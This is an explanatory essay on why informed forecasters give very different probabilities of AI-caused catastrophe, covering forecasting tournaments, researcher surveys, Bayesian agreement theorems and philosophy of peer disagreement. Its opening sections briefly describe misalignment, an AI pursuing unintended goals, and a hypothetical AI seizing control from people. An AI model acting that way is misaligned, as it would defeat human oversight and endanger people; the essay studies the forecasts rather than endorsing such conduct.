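# Why forecasters who share the same evidence disagree about AI catastrophe

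## What the forecasters disagree about, and by how much

For about ten years, researchers have been asking specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) how likely the technology is to destroy humanity or permanently cripple it. Some well-informed people still put the chance at around one in a thousand and others at about one in two, even though many of them have read the same papers and argued with one another at length.

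P(doom) is the usual shorthand for one person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. People who quote a p(doom) often don't say which disaster they mean or by what date, and both omissions matter a good deal. A more precise term for the event is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A pandemic that killed a third of the world's people would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

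Much of the worry concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They then have to find out what it does in situations unlike those it was trained on. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes the fear as unintended loss of control as people give AI systems more to do on their own. AI could also lead to disaster in other ways, such as a person using it to design a virus. Whether those belong in a p(doom) depends on how broadly one reads "causes".

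A further distinction separates what someone expects to happen from what they think would happen if nobody tried very hard to prevent it. The default outcome is what follows if developers build advanced AI with roughly present methods and make no exceptional effort to make it safe. A p(doom) mixes the default outcome with a guess about the effort:

p(doom) = P(effort) × P(catastrophe, given effort) + P(no effort) × P(catastrophe, given no effort)

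Two forecasters can hold identical views about the technology and still differ threefold in their p(doom), only because they disagree about politics. Suppose both think catastrophe has a 60% chance by default and a 5% chance if the world makes the effort to prevent it. The one who expects that effort with 80% probability arrives at a p(doom) of 16%, while the one who expects it with 20% probability arrives at 49%.

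A bare probability also doesn't show how much evidence stands behind it. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that the outcome will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The answers can be used to calculate a range from Belief, the weight of evidence for the outcome, to Plausibility, which is one minus the weight of evidence against it. In an invented example, a forecaster who assigns 0.05 to the evidence for catastrophe and 0.90 to the evidence against it gets a range from 5% to 10%, while one who assigns 0.05 and 0.30 gets a range from 5% to 70%. Both could honestly give a probability of "about 8%", though the first thinks the question is nearly settled and the second thinks very little is known yet.

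### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together experts on AI and other subjects that bear on human survival, and superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments. Those records come mostly from questions that resolved within two years, many of them geopolitical or economic, so it is unclear how well superforecasters can predict events as far off as 2100. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

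Participants forecast the chances of extinction and of catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years. FRI's summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, gives the medians for all causes combined. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. For extinction, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

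The experts' median probabilities of AI-caused catastrophe and extinction by 2100 were 12% and 3%, and the superforecasters' were 2.13% and 0.38%. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* compares these medians with other published estimates and calls even the low ones worryingly high. That is fair, since 0.38% is about a 1 in 260 chance that AI causes human extinction within a lifetime.

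The experts were gloomier in general, and especially about AI. Their estimates were about twice as high as the other group's for catastrophe from any cause, and nearly six times as high for catastrophe from AI. For extinction, they were six times as high for any cause and eight times as high for AI. A general tendency to expect the worst would explain some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

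### Eleven skeptics and eleven worriers

Large disagreements remained after months of exchange in the tournament. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a smaller, more intensive study to find out what sustained them. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together after agreeing on what evidence would change their minds. FRI described the design and findings in a 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and in a shorter post, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a journal version in 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*.

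FRI recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants because their forecasts were far apart. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts, referred partly by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and partly by the effective altruism community, a philanthropic movement in which worry about AI is common.

Both groups forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as either human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. This is a severe standard, given that world output now exceeds $100 trillion a year. It excludes a future in which billions of people live in comfort but AI systems make every important decision and humans can never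 regain control, though many people would call that doom.

The participants read background material, wrote and revised forecasts, argued online, and talked in pairs on video calls. They proposed cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

At the start, the median skeptic gave existential catastrophe a 0.10% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

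How much the gap narrowed depends on the scale. In percentage points it shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to about 19.9, and almost all of that change came from the concerned group. But percentage points are a poor measure near zero, where doubling an estimate barely changes the gap. Proportional changes are easier to compare using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The concerned group's median odds fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, while the skeptics' rose by a fifth, so both sides moved by modest and roughly similar amounts. The concerned group's odds were about 333 times the skeptics' at the start of the study and still about 208 times as high at the end.

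Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. FRI reports that many participants did not attribute their updates to arguments they had heard during the project. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited policy responses to AI. The study took place in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, when politicians were starting to pay attention to AI, and a concerned expert outside the study might well have made the same revision after reading the news. These three also seem to have become more hopeful that the world would depart from the default outcome, without changing their minds about what that outcome would be.

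FRI checked whether people could state the opposing case, both during the project and in follow-up surveys, and found that both groups summarised the other's arguments well. It treats this, together with the hours people put in, as moderate evidence against the idea that the disagreement persists through ignorance or lack of effort. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can summarise an argument fairly without finding it at all persuasive, and a test of summaries doesn't detect the difference. The result does rule out the possibility that the skeptics had never understood the worry.

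The study's small size and the way it selected participants limit what it can show. FRI chose the 22 participants for disagreeing, so the gap between the medians does not show how opinion is distributed among informed people generally. Someone with a p(doom) of 3%, for example, would not have fit in either group. Selection may also have affected how much people changed their minds, because someone with a strong view on a familiar question has usually heard the main counterarguments already and kept that view. Members of the concerned group whom a funder's staff recommended may have more in common than a worry about AI. Finally, one group was mostly superforecasters and the other was all domain experts, so the study cannot separate the effect of knowing about AI from the effect of practice on short-range forecasting questions.

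### Is the disagreement about words?

Two people can quote very different p(doom)s while agreeing about what is likely to happen, because one counts a permanent loss of control as doom and the other counts only extinction. A real disagreement remains after both people settle on the same event and date. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises behind each side's position into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Agreeing on terms resolves only the disagreements over definitional premises.

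FRI's participants all used the same definition and deadline, so confusion over terms is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.12% and 20%. In a follow-up survey, FRI also asked them about other events, including questions about the next 1,000 years, so the gap can be compared across questions.

| What AI causes | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecasts) | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
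| Deaths of more than 60% of humanity | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| A broader set of bad outcomes over 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

When the question is about mass death and no longer requires a million-year collapse, the ratio between the two groups' estimates falls, but the gap between them widens from 20 percentage points to 31. Disagreement over the word "existential" can't explain this. The typical concerned participant puts the chance that AI kills most of humanity at roughly one in three, and the typical skeptic puts it at one in a hundred.

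The groups seem close to agreement about the next 1,000 years. Their forecasts are only ten points apart for a broader set of outcomes that includes extinction, major declines in population and very low self-reported well-being. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) opened with the finding that even some sceptics of AI risk see a real chance of catastrophe in that period. The piece accompanied an interview with the economist Ezra Karger of FRI, published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and covers AI risk at length.

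But the forecast for 2100 and the 1,000-year forecast differ in both the deadline and the list of outcomes, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gap between them. If the skeptics' 30% were spread evenly over 1,000 years, the risk in any one year would be about 0.036%, and the total risk for the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 would be about 2.7%. The skeptics put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, less than a twentieth of that. So either they expect the danger to arrive late, or most of their 30% consists of outcomes that fall short of an existential catastrophe, or quite possibly both.

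Some of the gap in p(doom) by 2100 is a disagreement about how soon AI will become powerful. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Someone who expects this to happen in the twenty-fifth century can give a tiny probability of catastrophe by 2100 without being confident that AI is safe. This disagreement about timing is different from one about whether a very powerful AI system would turn on people, and an argument about how machines acquire goals is unlikely to settle it.

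The agreement over 1,000 years may also be weaker than it looks. Read literally, the category would include a population that shrinks over several centuries because people have fewer children once machines provide company and care. A skeptic could have had something like that in mind while a concerned participant was thinking of an AI system seizing control in the 2040s. They would have given similar numbers for futures with almost nothing in common, and the apparent agreement would hide a real dispute. The medians alone can't show whether this happened.

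What remains after one allows for definitions and timing is still large, and FRI put much of it down to differences in general outlook.

### Estimates in 2026

FRI chose the 22 people in its study because they disagreed. The best-known source on the views of the wider profession is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The group has run four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ* on the method. It fielded the latest in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026.

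*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the main results of a survey by AI Impacts. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The general question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

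The word "disempowerment" includes a future in which people are comfortable but powerless, which FRI's definition excluded, and the general question has no deadline. Both differences should raise the estimates, so the gap between this 10% and the skeptics' 0.12% doesn't show that ordinary AI researchers are eighty times more worried than superforecasters.

The spread of views within the profession is at least as informative as the median. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Views therefore range widely even among specialists who publish at the same conferences and, in many cases, review each other's papers.

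In the previous round, in October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the median on the general question was 5%. Some rise in worry over the next fourteen months seems likely, but the doubling of the median may exaggerate it. People answer questions like this in round numbers, and barely more than half of the later respondents said 10% or higher, so a small shift in opinion, or in who chose to reply, could have moved the median from 5% to 10%.

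Answers of this kind are also sensitive to phrasing. The same survey asked researchers when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answer was 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two questions seem to describe nearly the same state of affairs. AI Impacts does not know why the dates are 56 years apart, but suspects that the definitions and framing contribute. If phrasing can move a date by half a century, it probably affects estimates of the probability of extinction too.

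Someone can consistently think that AI has a 10% chance of ending in disaster some day and that deepfakes are the problem to work on this year. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question.

Forecasts that give much higher probabilities for the near future often refer to much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see the rest of the panel's answers and then revise. Its 272 participants put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years, if things carry on as they are, at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage, and a million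 deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the toll that FRI's tournament required for a catastrophe.

The AI Impacts sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws from. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of these companies. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, summarises them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at roughly 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and called that absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented and that people with something to say were the most likely to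 accept.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there was a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times quoted his deadline correctly in the body of its article, but wrote in the summary at the top that AI might wipe out humanity "this decade", which shortens his timeframe by about six years.

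## When shared evidence should produce agreement

Probability theory gives reason to expect two people who see the same evidence and reason correctly to reach the same conclusion, but only under certain conditions. Specialists still argue about whether real disputes meet those conditions.

A person's prior is the probability they give a hypothesis before taking some piece of evidence into account, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is simplest in odds:

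posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose one person in 100 has a disease, and a test comes back positive for 90% of people who have it and 9% of people who don't. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it raises the odds that a person has the disease from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%.

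The median skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.12%, while the concerned group put it at 20%. To move to 20%, the skeptic would need evidence about 208 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. That is 7.7 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. This is not a huge amount, since eight heads in a row favour a two-headed coin over a fair one by a factor of 256. In the coin example, though, everybody agrees how probable the heads are under each hypothesis.

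Even evidence that both groups read in exactly the same way might not bring them together:

| Likelihood ratio of the new evidence | Skeptic | Concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 100 | 11% | 96% | 85 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 99.6% | 45 |

Their odds differ by a factor of 208 in every row because the same likelihood ratio multiplies both. The gap in percentage points, however, more than quadruples before it starts to shrink. Someone who looked only at the percentages might conclude that the two had read the evidence in opposite ways, even though they agreed about it completely.

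### Agreement without sharing the evidence

People in a dispute usually know somewhat different things. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the game theorist Aumann (1976) proved that two people with different information must still have equal posteriors for an event if they have the same prior and their posteriors are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end, but neither has to know what evidence the other has.

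The proof is short. Ann's information divides the possible states of the world into groups, and she can tell which group she is in but can't tell apart the states within it. Bob's information also divides the states into groups, which may differ from Ann's. If their posteriors are common knowledge, there is a set of states, including the true one, that is made up of whole groups of Ann's and also of whole groups of Bob's. Throughout this set, Ann's posterior is p and Bob's is q. Since the event has probability p within each of Ann's groups in the set, it has probability p in the set as a whole. The same reasoning with Bob's groups gives q. Ann and Bob share a prior, so these two probabilities are the same, and p must equal q.

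Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree, as one of Aumann's examples shows. There are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and the event happens in states 1 and 4. Ann can tell only whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}. Bob can tell only whether it is 4. The true state is 1, so Ann gives the event a probability of 1/2, while Bob, who knows only that the state isn't 4, gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's number. But Bob can't rule out state 3, where Ann would not know whether his number was 1/3 or 1. He therefore can't be sure that Ann knows his number, and this gap in what they know about each other allows the disagreement to persist.

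Talking closes the gap. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, studied what happens when two people take turns announcing their current probabilities and updating on what they hear. Ann and Bob would proceed like this:

1. Ann says 1/2. Bob learns nothing, because she would have said 1/2 in any state.
2. Bob says 1/3. In state 4 he would have said 1, so both now know that the state isn't 4.
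3. Ann says 1/2 again. In state 3 she would now have known that the event had not happened and would have said 0, so Bob can rule out state 3.
4. Bob, left with states 1 and 2, says 1/2.

Ann gave the same number throughout, and Bob changed his because she had not changed hers. He was using her number to infer what she had seen rather than compromising with her.

*We Can't Disagree Forever*, a LessWrong post that borrows the 1982 paper's title, describes two people who start out in agreement but can still learn from each other. A coin lands on one side 90% of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Someone tosses it twice, and each person sees one of the two tosses, picked at random, without knowing which toss the other saw. Both see heads, so both think it 90% likely that the coin favours heads. When one of them announces this, the other moves to about 94%, because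 the announcement might reflect a second toss, whereas averaging their estimates would have left both at 90%.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that, with finitely many possibilities, the exchange always ends in agreement. It can take any number of steps, and in some examples both people repeat their conflicting estimates until the last step. They can also agree on a worse estimate than they would have reached by pooling their data. The LessWrong post illustrates this with two people who each privately roll a fair die and want to know whether the results match. Both say 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other's estimates, though comparing dice would tell them whether the results match.

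Such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. If the dice are very slightly biased, each roll leads to a slightly different probability, so announcing the probability reveals the roll. But this requires people to report exact probabilities, because "about 17%" reveals almost nothing about the roll.

### Arguments that go on for a long time

A long argument with no apparent progress doesn't by itself show that anyone is being unreasonable. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved in *Rational Dialogues* that almost any finite sequence of stated probabilities could come from two perfectly rational people with a common prior. The only exception is a sequence in which one person claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. In one of their examples, the two people say 1/4 four times between them and then both switch to 3/4.

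*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) gives an example in which Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. People in Alice's position usually expect to move the other person's estimate a little, perhaps to 10% or 15%. But if the two share a prior, and Alice has already taken Bob's 5% into account, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. It may turn out higher or lower, but she should not be able to predict which.

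Cowen and Hanson (2004) point out in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that people in real arguments easily predict whether the other person's next estimate will be higher or lower than their own. It nearly always falls on the side where the other person started. Any one such argument could be rational, but a consistent pattern of them could not, at least between people with common priors.

Aaronson found that honest people can reach agreement without an absurdly long conversation, though he had suspected that the length required was why they fail to agree. For two people to agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, on the order of 1/(δε²) messages are enough, however much each of them knows. Roughly, each surprising announcement reduces the uncertainty that their information can resolve, and that uncertainty is limited because the estimate must lie between 0 and 1. For agreement within ten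 percentage points nine times out of ten, the formula gives 1,000 messages multiplied by some constant.

The computation needed to reach agreement is much harder than the communication. Aaronson's method for people with limited computing power takes a number of steps exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), an expression that equals a billion in the same example, and he concedes that the method isn't practical. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open problem determining when the number two people agree on is approximately correct.

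Approximate agreement is also a weak guarantee for rare events, because it limits the difference between estimates in percentage points, not in odds. Estimates of 0.1% and 5% are within five percentage points of each other, but their odds differ by a factor of more than 50. Cowen and Hanson describe an extension to people who are nearly sure that the other is honest and has understood them. The smaller the chance they give to dishonesty or misunderstanding, the less their estimates can differ, but this limit is also in percentage points.

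### Where different priors come from

The theorem needs a common prior, though most of its other conditions can be relaxed considerably. Two people with different priors can disagree indefinitely, even when they know exactly where they differ. Aumann took the assumption of a common prior from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that rational people would have the same probabilities if they had always had the same information.

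In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists assume that people share the same prior probabilities but let their tastes differ. The standard theory of choice under uncertainty derives both tastes and probabilities separately for each person, so it gives no obvious reason to treat tastes as personal and probabilities as shared. Morris also uses the agreement theorem as evidence against the assumption. He argues that apparently rational people disagree in public all the time, so a theory in which they can't must be missing something important.

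Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, quotes this argument and objects that the theorem's proof needs more than a common prior. For example, it must also be common knowledge which prior the two people share and that both update by Bayes' rule on true information. Lederman gives examples in which two people share a prior and update correctly but disagree openly because one of these further conditions fails. This seems realistic, since two careful people could easily have the same prior while each suspects the other of having started with an odd one.

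If people's priors differ, something must have caused the difference, perhaps different schools or friends. Aaronson notes that one can treat any such influence as part of a person's experience and go back to before it happened, when the priors were still the same. Repeating this step eventually leads back to conception. Cowen and Hanson doubt that genes could hold detailed starting opinions, since people can have views on far more topics than DNA could encode. But genes could encode a general belief that one reasons better than other people. That belief, combined with chance differences in how people first encounter a topic, could keep them disagreeing about almost anything.

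Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks what people should conclude from beliefs about where their priors came from. He introduces a "pre-prior", which describes what someone would have believed before learning which priors nature had given to whom. If p₁ and p₂ are the priors of two people, and q₁ is the first person's pre-prior, he requires that for any event E

q₁(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E)

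Your prior should match what you would have believed on learning which prior nature had assigned to each person. Suppose two astronomers have seen the same data but disagree, because of their priors, about whether the universe is finite. If the first thinks nature was equally likely to have swapped their priors whether the universe is finite or infinite, then who got which prior is no evidence about the universe. By this condition, their priors must then agree. She can keep a different prior only if she believes that hers tracks the truth in a way that his does not, and the ordinary rules of genetic inheritance give her no reason to believe that.

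The mathematics is simple and correct, but one can reject the condition. Like a prior, a pre-prior is a starting point that came from somewhere. Its origins are no better than the prior's, so it isn't obvious why it should overrule the prior.

Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that people break rules they apply to others, not that they lie about their opinions. Most people would criticise a manager who trusted his own judgment over that of better-qualified staff, yet they favour their own opinions on equally poor grounds. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. The charge is fair against people who have no evidence that they reason better than their opponents. It is weaker against someone with a record of being right, though how much weaker depends on how closely the past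 questions resemble the new one.

### More data, and what the data mean

Enough shared evidence can make different priors matter less. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved this in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962) for two people who watch the same endless series of observations, provided neither has ruled out anything the other thinks possible. As the series goes on, their predictions about the rest of it almost certainly become arbitrarily close.

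Suppose Ann thinks every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, so she gives heads a 50% chance on the first toss. Bob starts with the beliefs Ann would have after seeing 98 tails in a row, so he gives heads a 1% chance. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, Ann is still at 50% and Bob is at about 26%. After 10,000 tosses, again half of them heads, Bob is at 49.5%. If Bob had been certain from the start that the coin always lands tails, the theorem would not have applied, and he could not have used Bayes' rule to revise his beliefs after the first heads. The theorem also gives no general limit on how long convergence takes, and an event that can happen only once doesn't provide many trials.

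People whose predictions have merged may still disagree about what explains the observations. Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed how this can happen in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016). Suppose that either A or B is true, and that two people see a long series of signals, each pointing to one or the other. They will end up agreeing if they both know how reliable the signals are, but may never agree if they are unsure.

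If 70% of the signals point to A, then either A is true and the signals are right 70% of the time, or B is true and they are right 30% of the time. Someone who starts with even odds on A and B, and thinks 70% accuracy is nine times as likely as 30%, will end at 90% for A. Someone who starts with the same even odds but thinks 30% accuracy is four times as likely as 70% will end at 20%. More signals won't bring them closer, because both already expect 70% of them to point to A. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz also found that even a tiny amount of uncertainty about the signals can leave a large disagreement, depending on exactly how each person distributes that uncertainty over the possible accuracies.

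The two people in this example share all their data. What they don't share is a likelihood function, the rule that gives the probability of each possible observation under each hypothesis. Dividing one person's version of Bayes' rule by the other's shows how the two sources of disagreement combine:

ratio of posterior odds = ratio of prior odds × ratio of likelihood ratios

People with the same priors and the same evidence will still end up disagreeing if they judge the strength of that evidence differently, and even small differences can add up. If Ann gives each of eight independent findings a likelihood ratio twice as large as Bob does, their odds will end up differing by a factor of 256. Sending Bob the data again won't narrow this gap, but explaining why a finding would be surprising under one of the hypotheses might.

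The agreement theorem assumes that people share a prior over hypotheses and observations together, so they cannot disagree about what any observation would mean.

### Can the same evidence support different answers?

Harsanyi's view has a counterpart in philosophy called the uniqueness thesis. According to this thesis, a body of evidence makes only one attitude to a claim fully rational, whoever has the evidence. Permissivists instead think that two people with the same evidence can have different credences, or degrees of confidence, and both be fully rational.

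Roger White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) defends uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude toward a claim. Suppose instead that the evidence in a trial permits a juror to believe the defendant guilty and equally permits her to believe him innocent. White asks why she shouldn't skip weighing the evidence and take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. On that supposition, either belief would be rational, and weighing the evidence seems no more likely than the pill to lead her to the truth.

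Miriam Schoenfield replied in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that people weigh evidence by their own standards, such as how much they value simplicity in a theory, and expect those standards to lead them to the truth. The juror therefore has a good reason to refuse the pill, even if she grants that someone with other standards could be just as rational. Thomas Kelly drew on William James's point that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate goals in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2014). Someone who cares more about avoiding errors can reasonably wait for more evidence before believing something. That explains why one person believes and another suspends judgment, but it explains less well why two people would settle on very different probabilities.

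White's argument is most convincing against the idea that the same evidence permits opposite conclusions. It is much weaker against a modest permissivist, who thinks some evidence allows any credence from 30% to 40%, but that range can't justify estimates that differ a hundredfold. Lederman describes a version of uniqueness that applies only to particular groups and subjects. Similar training might give scientists the same priors about their own field, for example, even if their priors about politics differ. If uniqueness is true in general, at least one of two people who disagree on the same evidence has made a mistake, but uniqueness doesn't help them find out which.

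### Disagreeing with an equal

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers when they have the same evidence and seem equally good at assessing it. When peers reach different conclusions, each has to decide how to respond. David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement: The Good News* (2007) gives the example of two friends splitting a restaurant bill equally. They are equally good at mental arithmetic, but one calculates that each share is $43 and the other gets $45. Both should clearly become much less confident in their own answer and consider the two answers about equally likely to be right.

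Adam Elga defended a general version of this, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He proposed that when you disagree with someone, you should give each person the same chance of being right that you would have given them before working through the question, had you considered a disagreement of this kind.

Kelly took the opposite side in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). He argued that if one person has weighed the evidence correctly and the other hasn't, the first doesn't need to change their view, because the evidence still supports it. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he defended a middle position, on which people should take account of both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees. Advice to stand firm when right is hard to apply, because people who have made a mistake usually feel right too.

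Many capable philosophers reject the equal weight view, so by its own standard its supporters seem bound to lose some confidence in it. The view also leaves open how to average two estimates. For estimates of one in a thousand and one in five, averaging the probabilities gives about 10%, while averaging the log odds gives about 1.6%.

Elga himself limited the view's scope. People who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related moral and factual questions. Each side can doubt the other's judgment because of its answers to those questions, before the argument about abortion starts, so neither regards the other as a peer. This is probably an accurate description of how people behave, but it also lets two groups with opposing outlooks keep dismissing each other without either being inconsistent.

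People may also underrate each other's judgment without good reason. *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) reports an experiment in which participants kept disagreeing even though they had enough information to agree. They discounted information when they had to infer it from other people's actions, but not when they saw it directly. Andreoni and Mylovanov suggest that participants probably doubted other people's decision-making too much. If so, someone who wants to change a colleague's mind will usually do better to share the observations behind an opinion than to state only the opinion.

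## Different starting points: past cases, chains of steps and the burden of proof

For a common event such as a house fire, an insurer can set a prior by counting what share of houses burned down in past years. Forecasters can't do that for AI catastrophe, because humanity has never gone extinct and has never shared the planet with machines more capable than itself. They instead base their priors on a reference class, a set of past cases they consider similar enough to be useful.

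Laplace's rule of succession is one simple way to turn a count into a probability. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts its chance of happening on the next trial at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The added numbers keep the answer above zero for something that has never happened. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 3,000 centuries, so the rule puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 1 in 3,002, or about 0.03%. Someone else might list the technologies that people once feared would end the world. If the list has 20 entries, all of them false alarms, the answer is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. A third person might note that North and South America each lost more than two-thirds of their genera of large mammals around the time humans arrived, which suggests a starting point above 60%.

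These starting points differ by a factor of about two thousand, before any facts about AI are considered. None of the three classes is clearly the right one. Anyone alive to check the record would find that humanity had always survived, no matter how lucky that survival had been. The length of the list of false alarms depends on who writes it. Africa, where large mammals evolved alongside people, lost only about a fifth of its large-mammal genera, and researchers still argue about how much a changing climate contributed to the American losses.

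Forecasters can combine several reference classes. A participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Wesley, pointed out that different classes give different priors, which should make people wary of very confident starting points. For example, someone could blend 0.03% from human history with 50% from encounters between species. Giving the species comparison a weight of 40% produces the concerned group's 20%. Producing the skeptics' 0.12% requires a weight of about 0.2%, which is close to ignoring the comparison. A skeptic could reasonably defend that low weight, because the comparison applies only if AI becomes far more capable than people before 2100. If the chance of that is 5%, an overall weight of 0.2% means a weight of about 4% if the comparison applies.

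### Slow change, or a smarter species

The two groups in the study started from different past cases. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants began with the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones extinct. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would carry on living alongside something smarter than they are.

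The belief in slow change also affects forecasts that aren't about extinction. FRI asked how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The skeptics' median probability was 2% and the concerned group's was 43%. The highest probability any skeptic gave, 11.2%, was below the lowest in the concerned group, 15%.

The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But they expected some important tasks to keep needing humans, as has happened with self-driving cars, and machines to master physical work later than mental work. Companies take years to adopt a new technology, and people tend to react when one starts hurting them. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for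 the median concerned participant. This is a strong case, because much of what it describes has happened many times with earlier technologies.

In all those earlier cases, however, people did the inventing, building and adopting. If AI takes over much of that work, the speed at which humans retrain and replace their equipment may matter much less. Slow change isn't necessarily safe, either. Many skeptics seem to think it would delay the danger more than remove it. For the study's broader set of bad outcomes, their median was 7.6% before 2100 and 12% for the century after, compared with 35% and 3% for the concerned group.

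The comparison between species at least involves a gap in ability, which is what worries people about AI. Humans didn't need to hate mammoths to help drive them to extinction; they wanted food and were good at getting it. Mammoths had already survived several ice ages, so their long record of survival was a poor guide to what would happen when a new kind of hunter arrived.

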